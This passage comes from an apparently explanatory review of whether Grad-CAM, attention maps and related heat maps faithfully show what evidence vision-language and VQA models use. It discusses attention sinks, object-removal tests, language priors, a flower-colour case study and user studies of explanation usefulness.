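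The tokens for these patches have extremely large numbers in a few positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only two positions out of several thousand are involved. The same positions have very large values in the marker that opens a text sequence, a well-known attention sink in language models. Kang and colleagues measure how far these numbers stand out in a token $x$ with $n$ numbers:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i^2}}$$

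Here $D$ is the set of special positions, and the denominator measures the typical size of the token's numbers. Kang and colleagues count a patch token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. When they blocked information from flowing from the sinks to the text, the model's performance hardly changed, but it dropped a lot when they did the same to an equal number of random patches. They do not explain how training turns particular patches into sinks.

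Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients should dim the sinks, but not always enough. Suppose a sink has an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.1, while a patch with real evidence has a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 1. The products are 0.03 and 0.02, so the sink is still brighter. If the software averages the gradients into one weight per head, the sink is 15 times as bright as the patch. Grad-CAM maps made from the tokens themselves might also highlight sinks, because the formula would multiply the sinks' very large numbers by a weight that all the patches share. Kang and colleagues measured attention weights and didn't test this.

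Zhang and colleagues' relative attention reduces the effect of sinks by dividing each region's attention for the question by its attention for a general description of the image. A sink that gets 0.30 for both has a relative attention of 1. A street sign that gets 0.02 for the question and 0.005 for the description has a relative attention of 4, so it appears brighter than the sink. But this can also dim real evidence. A general description of the surfing photograph would probably mention the man, so relative attention could make him look unimportant even if the answer "No" depended on him.

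Another option is to subtract each part's average attention, as Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) did in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*. They did this to remove effects such as a placeholder at the start of the input, which took about 0.3 of LLaVA-OneVision's attention in one example. After this subtraction, the model's attention to the image peaked when it named a fruit in the picture, and its attention to the text peaked when it solved an unrelated maths puzzle. Blocking attention to the image at its peak badly damaged the response. Gupta and colleagues treated the image as a single block, so their results show when the model used the image, but not which region.

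Pixel gradients can also highlight empty background. Zhang and colleagues sometimes found high gradients in areas of constant colour, such as blue sky, so their software dims areas without edges. Dimming makes sense when looking for small details to enlarge, but it would be a mistake when explaining why a model said the weather was good, because the blue sky might be the evidence.

### When the background is evidence

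Chen and colleagues asked people "Is it raining?" about a photograph that showed no raindrops. People answered yes because of the umbrellas, puddles and wet ground. When asked which part of the image was most informative, they chose both a puddle and the background. A VQA map that highlights the pavement could therefore be faithful and also point to good evidence, even though the question doesn't mention the pavement.

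A puddle that the model used could look the same on the map as an attention sink that happened to fall on the pavement. Someone could tell them apart by editing the pavement to look dry and seeing whether the answer changes.

Context can also mislead a model. Fan and colleagues altered some letters in familiar words and blurred the result. A model reported the text "pub:l:c priva7e" in one picture as "public private". It seems to have relied on what the words usually look like. A map that was bright on the writing would show the right region but couldn't show that the model had corrected the spelling.

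### Removing objects that shouldn't matter

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether VQA models rely on irrelevant objects. They took photographs with labelled objects and removed every instance of one type that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard. Software filled the gap with invented background. To limit damage to the image, they removed only objects that covered less than 10% of it and hardly overlapped with the objects in the question.

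Three models were tested on more than 100,000 edited examples. CNN+LSTM has the same basic design as the surfing model, SAAA also has attention, and SNMN breaks each question into smaller tasks.

| Model | Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 17.89% | 7.44% | 6.93% | 3.53% |
| SAAA | 7.85% | 3.47% | 2.79% | 1.58% |
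| SNMN | 6.52% | 2.85% | 2.55% | 1.12% |

More than a third of the changes corrected a wrong answer. In one photograph, the models gave the right colour for a balloon only after a pink umbrella was removed. In another, they recognised a kitchen once a bowl was removed. If the models had confused the umbrella with the balloon, a faithful heat map for the original answer would have highlighted the umbrella, which would look wrong to a reader even though the error was in the model and not the map.

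Agarwal and colleagues argue that these corrections can't be accidents, because the models choose from 3,000 answers and a random change would rarely produce the right one. But a model doesn't choose at random from all 3,000. If the right answer was already a close second, a slight disturbance anywhere in the picture could be enough to put it first.

The size of the missing object made little difference. For the CNN+LSTM model, right answers became wrong about 7% of the time when the object covered less than 1% of the image, and 8.7% of the time when it covered 9% to 10%. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because Agarwal and colleagues excluded larger objects and objects relevant to the question.

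Agarwal and colleagues also had three people check 4,960 edited examples in which at least one model had changed its answer. In 91.3% of them, all three agreed that the original correct answer still applied. So a change in the correct answer doesn't explain most of these cases. The check doesn't show whether the models reacted to traces of the editing.

Traces left by software that fills gaps in images can affect a model's output. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports that better repairs led to more stable captions, and that flaws in the repair drew the model's attention towards the repaired area. The experiments used captioning instead of VQA, but the same problem could affect any test that removes objects. A useful control would be to cut out and repair a piece of empty background the same size as the object, then see how often the answer changes.

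More recent studies use better editing software or add objects instead of removing them:

- *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) applies Agarwal and colleagues' design to models that also explain their answers in words. It uses newer software to remove objects unrelated to the question and answer.
- *RECAP* (2026) pastes an unrelated icon, 40 pixels wide, into a corner of the image. The icon is the same size in every photograph before the model resizes it. In a photograph 1,344 pixels wide, it would shrink to less than one LLaVA-1.5 patch, so the test may be easier with larger photographs.
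- *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes the object that the model is supposed to find. A model may still report the object because the background suggests it, so the paper keeps only cases where the model found the object before the edit and not afterwards.

The filter in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* reduced 6,403 labelled objects to 2,248. The other 65% included both hallucinated objects and objects that at least one of the three models had failed to find in the original photograph. The need for such a filter is still a reason to be cautious about deletion tests. If a model still reports a surfboard after someone has removed it, the sea may have been enough evidence for the answer.

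### Which studies measured Grad-CAM?

Most of this evidence concerns accuracy or attention weights.

| Study | What the researchers changed or compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Size, by adding close-ups | Accuracy, attention weights and related gradient maps |
| Fan and colleagues | Size, position, rotation and background | Accuracy and consistency of answers |
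| Chen and colleagues | People and models on the same photographs | Answers and attention weights |
| Kang and colleagues | Information from sink patches | Accuracy and attention weights |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Presence of irrelevant objects | Answers, with a few attention maps |
| Wen and colleagues | Presence of one object at a time | Descriptions, with Grad-CAM and attention maps for one model |

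Wen and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for Qwen3-VL-4B as it described their photographs. They made one map for each token of the description, combined the maps by keeping the highest value at each point, and scored each object by the highest value inside its outline. They then ranked the objects by score and compared this with a ranking of how much each object mattered to the description, measured by removing objects. The average rank correlation was −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1, so objects that were brighter on the Grad-CAM map tended to matter less to the description. Plain attention weights did about as badly, at −0.34.

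The negative correlation is surprising because two effects should have pushed it upwards. Large objects contain more cells, so they have more chances to include a high value, and they also tended to matter more when removed. Wen and colleagues say the maps were often cluttered or nearly empty and highlighted irrelevant places. Combining the maps for every token may have added to the clutter, since a single bright spot for "the" could decide an object's score. The result is a serious warning about using Grad-CAM this way on this model, but the task had no question and the study didn't report how Grad-CAM values varied with object size.

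No controlled study appears to have varied both object size and background while recording Grad-CAM maps for VQA, though one may exist. A researcher could paste the same sign into several scenes at several sizes, ask the model what the sign says, and save the Grad-CAM map each time. They would also need to blank out the writing and ask again. If the map moved to the background but blanking out the writing still changed the answer, the map would be wrong. If blanking it out did not change the answer, the model might have switched to other evidence, and the map could be right.

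## When the map highlights something irrelevant and the answer is wrong, is that the cause?

In the flower example from Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision answered yellow, and the heat map highlighted the pistil, in the middle of the flower, instead of the petals. They conclude that the model gave the wrong colour because it had located the pistil. They also say that the highlighted regions often reveal why a model got something wrong.

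This explanation combines two claims: that the pistil made the model answer "yellow", and that the model would have got the colour right if it hadn't used the pistil. Suppose the petals are pink. If someone covered the pistil and the model then answered "white", the pistil would explain why the model had said "yellow", but not why it couldn't name the petals' colour.

Xing and colleagues made this map by removing and restoring parts of the image, but they don't report what the model answers when only the pistil is missing.

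### Why the model might have answered "yellow"

At least four explanations fit the same map. They differ in what should happen when someone edits the pistil out of the photograph.

The simplest explanation is that the model mistook the pistil for the object the question was about and reported the pistil's colour correctly. If so, removing the pistil from the image should make "yellow" much less probable, and "pink" should probably take its place.

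The answer may instead have come from the language prior. If questions about flowers in the training data often had the answer "yellow", the model might favor that answer whatever the photograph shows. A map for "yellow" would still be bright somewhere, and the pistil is the part that best fits the word. Editing out the pistil might then make "yellow" a little less probable, but the answer should stay the same. Xing and colleagues dropped questions whose answers hardly depended on the image, so if they kept the flower question, the prior is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it could still have made the difference if "yellow" and another answer were almost equally probable.

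The map could also be wrong about what the model used. The model may have relied on yellow light on the petals, or yellow flowers in the background, which the map failed to show. Removing the pistil would then make almost no difference to the answer. This error is more likely with Grad-CAM than with a map made by removing and restoring regions.

Finally, the pistil may matter only in combination with other parts of the picture. The model might recognise the species from the pistil and petals, then answer with that species' usual colour. Removing the pistil would change the answer, just as it would if the model had read the colour from the pistil, even though the model did not use the pistil's colour.

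So removing the pistil narrows down the explanations but doesn't show which one is right. If the model still says "yellow", the language prior or an artefact becomes more likely. If the answer changes, the model may have read the pistil's colour, or it may have used the pistil along with something else.

*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating an object's real size from a single photograph. A wrong estimate doesn't show whether the model misidentified the object, misjudged how large it appeared or misread the geometry of the scene, and a right estimate may come from knowing how big such objects usually are. Large models that saw the photographs beat ChatGPT 5.5, which answered without them, on only one of the two test sets. The paper therefore changes one source of evidence at a time and compares a model's answers before and after.

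### Right answers from irrelevant regions

If irrelevant regions cause wrong answers, they should at least be highlighted more often when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Xing and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 answering four counting questions. The map highlighted the relevant objects for two questions and something irrelevant for the other two, and in each pair the model got one count right and one wrong.

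They then sorted 100 randomly chosen samples in the same way, by whether the answer was correct and whether the highlighted region was plausible. The samples included questions about spatial relations, attributes such as colour, counting, the whole scene, and reasoning. The models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian, which combines several image encoders.

For questions about the whole scene, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian all tended to answer correctly, with maps that highlighted plausible regions. They often failed on spatial and reasoning questions even when the map highlighted the right region. LLaVA-OneVision's highlighted regions were more plausible than LLaVA-1.5's on most kinds of question, but this didn't always make it more accurate. Cambrian did well at counting, although its maps often highlighted regions that a person wouldn't have chosen.

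Xing and colleagues call this analysis subjective. They don't report how many people judged the maps, how often those people agreed, or whether they knew which answers were wrong. Knowing could matter a lot, because a judge who knows that "yellow" is wrong has a reason to find fault with the pistil. The groups are also small, because 100 samples divided among five kinds of question and four combinations average five per group.

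Even with reliable judgements, the wrong answers alone can't show whether irrelevant regions are to blame. Suppose the sorting had come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Plausible region | Irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 36 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 24 | 16 |

In this example, the map highlights something irrelevant for 40% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, so mistakes are no more common when the highlighted region is irrelevant. Someone who looked only at the 40 wrong answers would miss this, because they would find 16 cases like the flower, each with a convincing explanation. A higher share among the wrong answers would be some evidence for a link, although a cluttered photograph could cause both the irrelevant highlighting and the mistake.

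Results from Xing and colleagues suggest that maps will often highlight regions that look irrelevant, whether the answer is right or wrong. When they compared their maps with the human attention maps in VQA-HAT, the rank correlations were −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, so the parts of an image that mattered most to people tended to rank slightly lower on the models' maps. The overlap was only about 1%. Part of this gap may come from the search, which penalises maps that cover a large area, while human attention maps can be broad. But if the maps usually differ this much from what people look at, a mismatch on one wrong answer is weak evidence of why that answer was wrong.

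### Concentrated maps and hallucinated objects

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, used a form of Grad-CAM to compare maps for right and wrong answers on a larger scale. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether particular objects were in a photograph. They define object hallucination more broadly than usual, including missing an object that is present as well as reporting one that is absent.

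They used Smooth Grad-CAM, which adds random noise to several copies of the photograph, makes a Grad-CAM map for each copy and averages the maps. For 500 hallucinated and 500 correct samples, they then measured how spread out the map was, using normalised entropy. If the values of a map with $n$ cells are scaled to add up to 1, and $p_i$ is the value of cell $i$, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

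It is 0 when all the brightness is in one cell and 1 when every cell is equally bright. Here are some values for a map with four cells, in a photograph with a truck at top left:

| Map | Top left (truck) | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly on the truck | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Mostly on empty road | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
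| Everywhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The maps' entropy was 5.1% higher than for correct answers when the model missed an object that was present, and 6.2% lower when it reported an object that was absent. These differences are modest: if the maps for correct answers had an average entropy of 0.80, a 5.1% increase would raise it to 0.84.

Xu and colleagues interpret the results as misdirected attention. They think the model misses objects because its attention is too scattered, and reports absent objects because its attention settles on an irrelevant region. But entropy measures only how spread out a map is. In the table, the map on the truck and the map on empty road have the same entropy, although only one is in the right place. The evidence about location comes from a few example maps. In one, the model reported an absent object and the map was bright on something that looked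 similar. In another, the model missed the real object and the map was bright on irrelevant regions.

There is also a simpler way to describe the entropy results:

| Object | Model's answer | Correct? | Map, compared with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | Yes | More concentrated |
| Present | No | No | More spread out |
| Absent | No | Yes | More spread out |
| Absent | Yes | No | More concentrated |

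The maps are more concentrated when the model answers "yes", whether or not the object is there. This would make sense even for a model that always used the right evidence, because a "yes" usually depends on one part of the picture, while a "no" depends on the object being absent from all of it. The entropy of a map may therefore reflect which answer the model gave rather than whether it was wrong, in which case a concentrated map can't distinguish a correct "yes" from a hallucinated one.

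The target score makes the maps harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues define it as the sum of the output logits. If that sum covers every word the model could write next, it includes the logits for both "yes" and "no", so the map doesn't show why the model chose one over the other.

### What the image-quality experiments can show

To find out whether poor visual information causes hallucinations, Xu and colleagues changed the quality of the image or of the image encoder. They then measured LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects:

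| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Random noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image reduced to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker image encoder | 82.2% |
| Stronger image encoder | 86.4% |

This is reasonable evidence that worse visual information leads to more mistakes about objects. It doesn't show that the highlighted region caused those mistakes, because every change affected the whole image or the whole encoder. Such changes could cause mistakes even when the model relies on the right region.

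Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model. They flipped its answers by making small changes to photographs, then trained it to match the text with the original photograph rather than the altered one. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, but only to 84.9% when they replaced the altered photographs with false captions written by GPT-5.5. This supports their view that language priors aren't the only source of hallucinations. But the training updated the image encoder, the language model and the connection between them, so the higher accuracy doesn't show whether the model had been using the wrong region.

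*AnswerMap* addresses the question more directly because it greyed out the highlighted region itself. Most of the hallucinated "yes" answers then changed.

### Looking at the right place and still getting it wrong

Looking at the wrong region may not be the main cause of wrong answers, because models also attend to the right region when they answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* tested several models on VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. In the models' deeper layers, the marked regions received more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In the paper's examples, one model refused to answer although the evidence was there, one gave only part of the answer, and one invented a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver". The paper suggests that the model made this link because the two phrases often occur together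 in its training text.

The paper also measured how well each layer's attention picks out the evidence in 100 TextVQA examples. In the four best layers of LLaVA-1.5, a random patch from the marked region received more attention than a random patch from elsewhere about 92% of the time.

To see whether the models could use this evidence better, the paper darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and told the model to rely on words in the highlighted region. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average share of exactly correct answers on four datasets rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, so in some cases the model had located the evidence but hadn't used it well.

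These results are about attention weights, and a Grad-CAM map for the same wrong answers could highlight different regions. According to the paper itself, attention may not capture everything about how a model locates evidence.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, studied the problem without heat maps. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked five leading models of the time to count the stripes or legs. The models got every question right on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. In 75.70% of cases they gave the answer expected from general knowledge, such as three stripes or four legs.

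A heat map for one of these wrong answers could easily highlight the legs. It would look sensible and might even be faithful, but it wouldn't explain why the model answered "four".

To find out where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, the model from the flower example. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time using the image encoder's output, and 89.08% of the time using the language model's last layer. The full model was right only 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Information about the extra leg was still available in the language model's last layer, but the model's answers didn't reflect it.

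*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracing, layer by layer, whether a model favours the answer that fits the image or the one that fits the language prior. How strongly the model encoded the visual information hardly predicted whether it would answer correctly (correlation 0.198). The gap between the two answers' logits in the final layer predicted this much better (0.847), but that is less surprising because the model chooses its answer from those logits. In the flower example, the model could have encoded the pink of the petals even though it answered "yellow".

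*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) changed the wording instead of the picture. The models first answered separate questions about the visual evidence, then completed a caption. Even when a model had judged the evidence correctly, it did worse on captions with a very strong language prior. Rewording a caption to weaken the prior could change the final answer while the judgements about the image stayed the same. The paper constructed its 500 pairs of captions to show this effect, so they are evidence that it can happen but don't measure how often it does.

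### When an irrelevant region triggers the prior

The language prior and the irrelevant region can both contribute to the same wrong answer. A model can't apply a learned association between Adidas and three stripes until something in the picture suggests Adidas, and that could be the shape of the shoe. A map that was bright on the shoe and dim on the stripes would look wrong, but it might correctly show what led the model to answer "three".

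Vo and colleagues tested this by removing or changing the background in their pictures. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched general knowledge fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. So parts of the picture irrelevant to the count had contributed to many of the wrong answers. The background wasn't the only problem, because the models still got most of the questions wrong.

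When Vo and colleagues cropped the animal pictures to the lower half, where the legs were, the small LLaVA-OneVision model's answers matched the familiar number 78.30% of the time, down from 99.43%. But its accuracy also fell, from 49.71% to 41.95%. The rest of the picture had made the model more likely to say "four", yet removing it didn't help the model count. Covering the flower's pistil could similarly make the model switch from "yellow" to another wrong colour.

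### A chest drain on an X-ray

The difference between these explanations matters in medicine. Suppose a doctor gives a VQA model a chest X-ray and asks whether the patient has a collapsed lung. The model answers yes, but the lung has already expanded again. The Grad-CAM map highlights a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out the air around a collapsed lung.

The doctor might conclude that the model has learned to treat drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, which is plausible because the two often appear together. But the model may instead have misidentified a fold of skin as the edge of the lung, and the map may have highlighted the drain because it was nearby or easy to detect.

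To test this, someone could edit the drain out of the X-ray while leaving the lung behind it intact. Covering the drain with a grey box would be a poor choice because the box might also hide the edge of the lung. As a control, they could edit out another thin, bright object, such as a monitoring wire. They could also add a drain to X-rays of healthy lungs and see whether the model's answer changes to a collapsed lung.

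If the drain caused the wrong answer, the model may need more training examples of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung. Those examples won't help much if the skin fold caused it. The heat map looks the same in both cases, so a developer who relied on it could spend months fixing the wrong problem.

### Testing the flower

The same approach works for the flower, with one map for "yellow" and one for "pink", both made from the same layer and shown on the same colour scale. If the "pink" map is bright on the petals, the petals probably supported the right answer, but not enough. If both maps are bright on the pistil, the brightness there isn't specific to "yellow" and is weaker evidence that the pistil led to that answer. Using the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "pink" as the target score also gives a map of what favoured "yellow" over "pink".

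The maps only suggest which regions to test. The next step is to replace the pistil with something that looks like petal, ask the question again and record the probabilities of both colours. As a control, one removes a random region of the same size, such as a piece of leaf. Then one shows the pistil alone, with the rest of the picture in neutral grey, because blurring would leave the petals pink. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

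| What the model sees | Probability of "yellow" | Probability of "pink" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pistil removed | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Piece of leaf removed | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Pistil alone | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Removing the pistil changes the model's answer from "yellow" to the correct colour, and removing the piece of leaf has almost no effect. These results would support both claims in Xing and colleagues' explanation.

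Other results would need a different reading:

- **"Yellow" and "pink" are both improbable without the pistil.** The pistil led the model to say "yellow", but the model also has some other difficulty with the petals.
- **"Yellow" remains probable without the pistil.** The next test is to remove the whole picture. If the model still says "yellow", the language prior is the likely cause. If it doesn't, the evidence was somewhere else in the picture and the map missed it.
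- **Removing the leaf changes the answer as much as removing the pistil.** The answer is fragile, and the test can't single out the pistil. Xu and colleagues could flip answers by changing each pixel by no more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. They chose those changes deliberately, so a random edit is much less likely to have this effect, but a close decision may not need much of a push.
- **The pistil alone doesn't produce "yellow", although removing it changes the answer.** The model probably needs the pistil together with another part of the flower.

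The test with the pistil alone is the weakest of these. Almost any model would answer "yellow" if a yellow disc were the only coloured thing in the picture, whatever it had used in the original photograph. A better test is to make the pistil red. If the answer changes to "red", it is almost certainly based on the pistil's colour, because recognising the species and giving its usual colour should not produce that answer.

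Rewording the question takes even less work. If the model answers "pink" when asked for the colour of the petals, it can identify their colour, and the original mistake probably involved the word "flower".

All of this concerns one photograph. To test whether the model regularly gives the colour of a flower's centre instead of its petals, one could ask about a daisy with a yellow centre and white petals, and a sunflower with a brown centre and yellow petals. A model that answers from the centre would output "yellow" for the daisy and "brown" for the sunflower, while a model with a strong prior for "yellow" would output "yellow" for both.

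## Do the maps help people judge an answer?

The tests for the flower need several edited photographs and access to the model's probabilities, but most people who see a heat map have only the map, the photograph and the answer. A map could closely match where people look and still not help them spot a wrong answer.

### Asking people to sharpen a photograph

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with human attention maps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). To make these maps, online workers saw a blurred photograph and a question, and dragged the mouse over the parts they wanted to see clearly. Each further stroke made an area sharper, and the map shows how much the worker sharpened each area.

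Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers didn't know the answer and had to type it in. A worker asked to count the players in a photograph of three might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third. In the second version, workers saw the right answer and sharpened as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. In the third, they also saw the original photograph.

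Das and colleagues then showed the partly sharpened photographs to other people and asked them the questions. They answered correctly 80.0% of the time with the original photographs, compared with 75.2% with photographs from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third. The second version therefore lost very little of the evidence.

In the second version, the human maps show what someone who already knows the right answer would reveal to someone else, so they aren't quite a record of where people look. If a model answers "No" and the right answer is "Yes", the human map marks the evidence for "Yes", while a Grad-CAM map for the model's answer should mark the evidence for "No".

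### What a correlation of 0.136 means

To compare two maps, Das and colleagues shrink both to 14 by 14 cells, rank the 196 cells by brightness and correlate the rankings. Selvaraju and colleagues used this procedure on 1,374 question-image pairs and got an average correlation of 0.136 for Grad-CAM. The other figures in the table come from Das and colleagues.

| Map compared with a person's map | Average rank correlation |
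|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Prediction of where people look when there is no question | 0.497 |
| A bright spot in the centre of every picture | 0.458 |
| Attention weights from the more accurate of two VQA models | 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM, from a VQA model without attention | 0.136 |
| Random map | 0 |

A spot in the middle of every picture, whatever the question or photograph, matched the human maps more than three times as well as Grad-CAM did, partly because people tend to ask about things near the centre. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that had no positive correlation with the central spot, the score for the attention weights fell to 0.114 and the score for the question-free prediction fell to −0.063. Selvaraju and colleagues give no figure for Grad-CAM on those maps, so some of its 0.136 may also come from highlighting the centre.

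Rank correlation makes every method look somewhat worse than it is. If two maps agreed perfectly on the brightest 20% of cells, but the other 80% were equally dim and ranked in random order, their correlation would be only about 0.49. Maps from two people have the same problem, so their correlation of 0.623 is a fairer ceiling than 1. Grad-CAM's correlation was about 22% of that.

The ceiling can be much lower. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described photographs or said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. Two people's gaze maps correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27 on average. One captioning model's attention weights reached 0.243, 89% of the ceiling for that task. But the models that best matched human gaze changed their maps less between the two tasks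 than people did, so, like the central spot, they could match people fairly well without responding much to the task.

### Why a mismatch doesn't make a map unfaithful

A human attention map contains no information about the model. If the model uses different evidence from a person, a map that faithfully shows the model's evidence must differ from the person's map. Xing and colleagues make the same point about their own maps.

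Shen gives an example in which a model's map differed from the human map but still highlighted good evidence. Asked what type of court was in a photograph, the model correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. The human map highlighted the player, while the map from Shen's method, GLIMPSE, highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another example, the model wrongly described a men's restroom as unisex, and the map highlighted the sinks rather than the urinal. If the model relied on the sinks, a map that matched people by highlighting the urinal would have hidden the reason for the error.

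Shen repeated the comparison with human maps on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much newer multimodal language model, and ran deletion and insertion tests on the same kinds of map. The deletion and insertion scores below cover only the first 30% of the image's patches.

| Map | Correlation with people | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attention | | 0.589 | 0.502 |
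| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Attention weights | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |

The low match between Grad-CAM and people's attention therefore recurred on a newer model, at least for Shen's version, which takes gradients at the final layer. But the correlations for this one model run from −0.153 to 0.250 depending on the mapping method, so a low value can't show that the model relies on unusual parts of the image. Shen suspects that the mapping method also caused the negative correlations Xing and colleagues found between their maps and people's attention. The two studies used different models and perhaps different questions, so this is still a guess.

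More surprisingly, the first row shows that removing the regions people had sharpened damaged the model's answers more than removing the regions any automatic method highlighted. This model evidently depended on much the same regions as people, though Shen could establish that only by removing parts of the image. When a map of such a model doesn't match the regions people chose, that is a reason to be suspicious of the map, but the same mismatch could be a sign that the map is right if the model answers from the background.

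### The first user studies tested image classifiers

Selvaraju and colleagues tested in two studies whether their maps help people, but neither study involved VQA. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant of Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Grad-CAM's pictures hardly changed when they randomised a classifier's weights.

One study used photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, with a separate map for each kind. When 43 online workers were asked which of the two objects each map depicted, they were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. The study tested whether people can recognise the target of a map, not whether they can tell that a model is wrong.

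The other study was about trust. A group of 54 workers saw explanation images from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, and rated which seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues included only photographs that both classifiers had labelled correctly. This was a sensible way to separate the effect of the explanation image from the effect of the answer, but it meant that no worker had to spot a mistake.

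### Predicting what a VQA model will do

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested Grad-CAM on VQA directly in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They gave online workers two tasks about a VQA model. In failure prediction, workers saw a photograph and a question and guessed whether the model would answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, they guessed the model's exact answer from 1,000 possibilities.

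In the study, 280 workers each worked on a single question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photographs. The first 50 photographs were for practice and the last 50 were the test. Some workers got feedback after every practice photograph and others got none.

| Task | Simple strategy | People without feedback | People after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
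| Will Vicki be right? | 58.29% (always say yes) | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| What will Vicki answer? | 31.43% (its most common answer to the question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Seeing fifty examples with feedback helped workers a lot. They learned, for instance, that Vicki usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and that it was bad at counting.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM map for Vicki's most confident answer, its attention weights over the image and the question, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. They showed the explanation throughout, only during practice with feedback, or only in the test to people who had had no feedback. No explanation made a statistically significant difference on either task, whenever it was shown. Because the workers were divided among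 so many conditions, the study could have missed a small benefit, but any benefit was probably much smaller than that of feedback.

The maps may have contained information that people couldn't use. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted Vicki's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and general image features. The networks learned from far more examples than the workers did. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

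Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) reported a more encouraging result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. They asked 90 people to predict whether a VQA model would answer correctly, over more than 10,000 trials. The groups that saw explanations predicted better than the control group, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the model was wrong, which is when help matters most.

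This result calls for caution. The maps came from attention weights, not Grad-CAM, and some groups also saw written explanations and labelled boxes that drew on human descriptions of the photograph. These could have given people information about the picture that the model didn't have. The statistical test also appears to treat each trial as independent, although each person contributed many trials. This can make a difference between groups of 15 people look more certain than it is.

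In both studies, people made their predictions before seeing the model's answer. Someone looking at the surfer's map already knows the model answered "No" and can see in the photograph that the man is riding a wave. For ordinary photographs, people can usually check an answer better by looking at the picture than at a heat map.

### Sensible maps for wrong answers

A map is most likely to do harm when it looks right and the reader can't easily check the answer. Ray and colleagues report that attention maps often misled VQA users by pointing to relevant regions when the answer was wrong. They propose a second map, called an error map, that highlights regions where the model is likely to make a mistake. In their user studies, error maps improved people's understanding of whether the model was correct by an expected 30% over the older maps.

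The problem persists in newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that attention to the right region was about equally strong whether the answer was right or wrong, so a reader would learn little about correctness from seeing that region lit up. Vo and colleagues show Qwen2.5-VL-7B attending to the relevant details of altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals while giving the wrong count, so a reader who took those maps as a sign of careful counting would trust a wrong answer.

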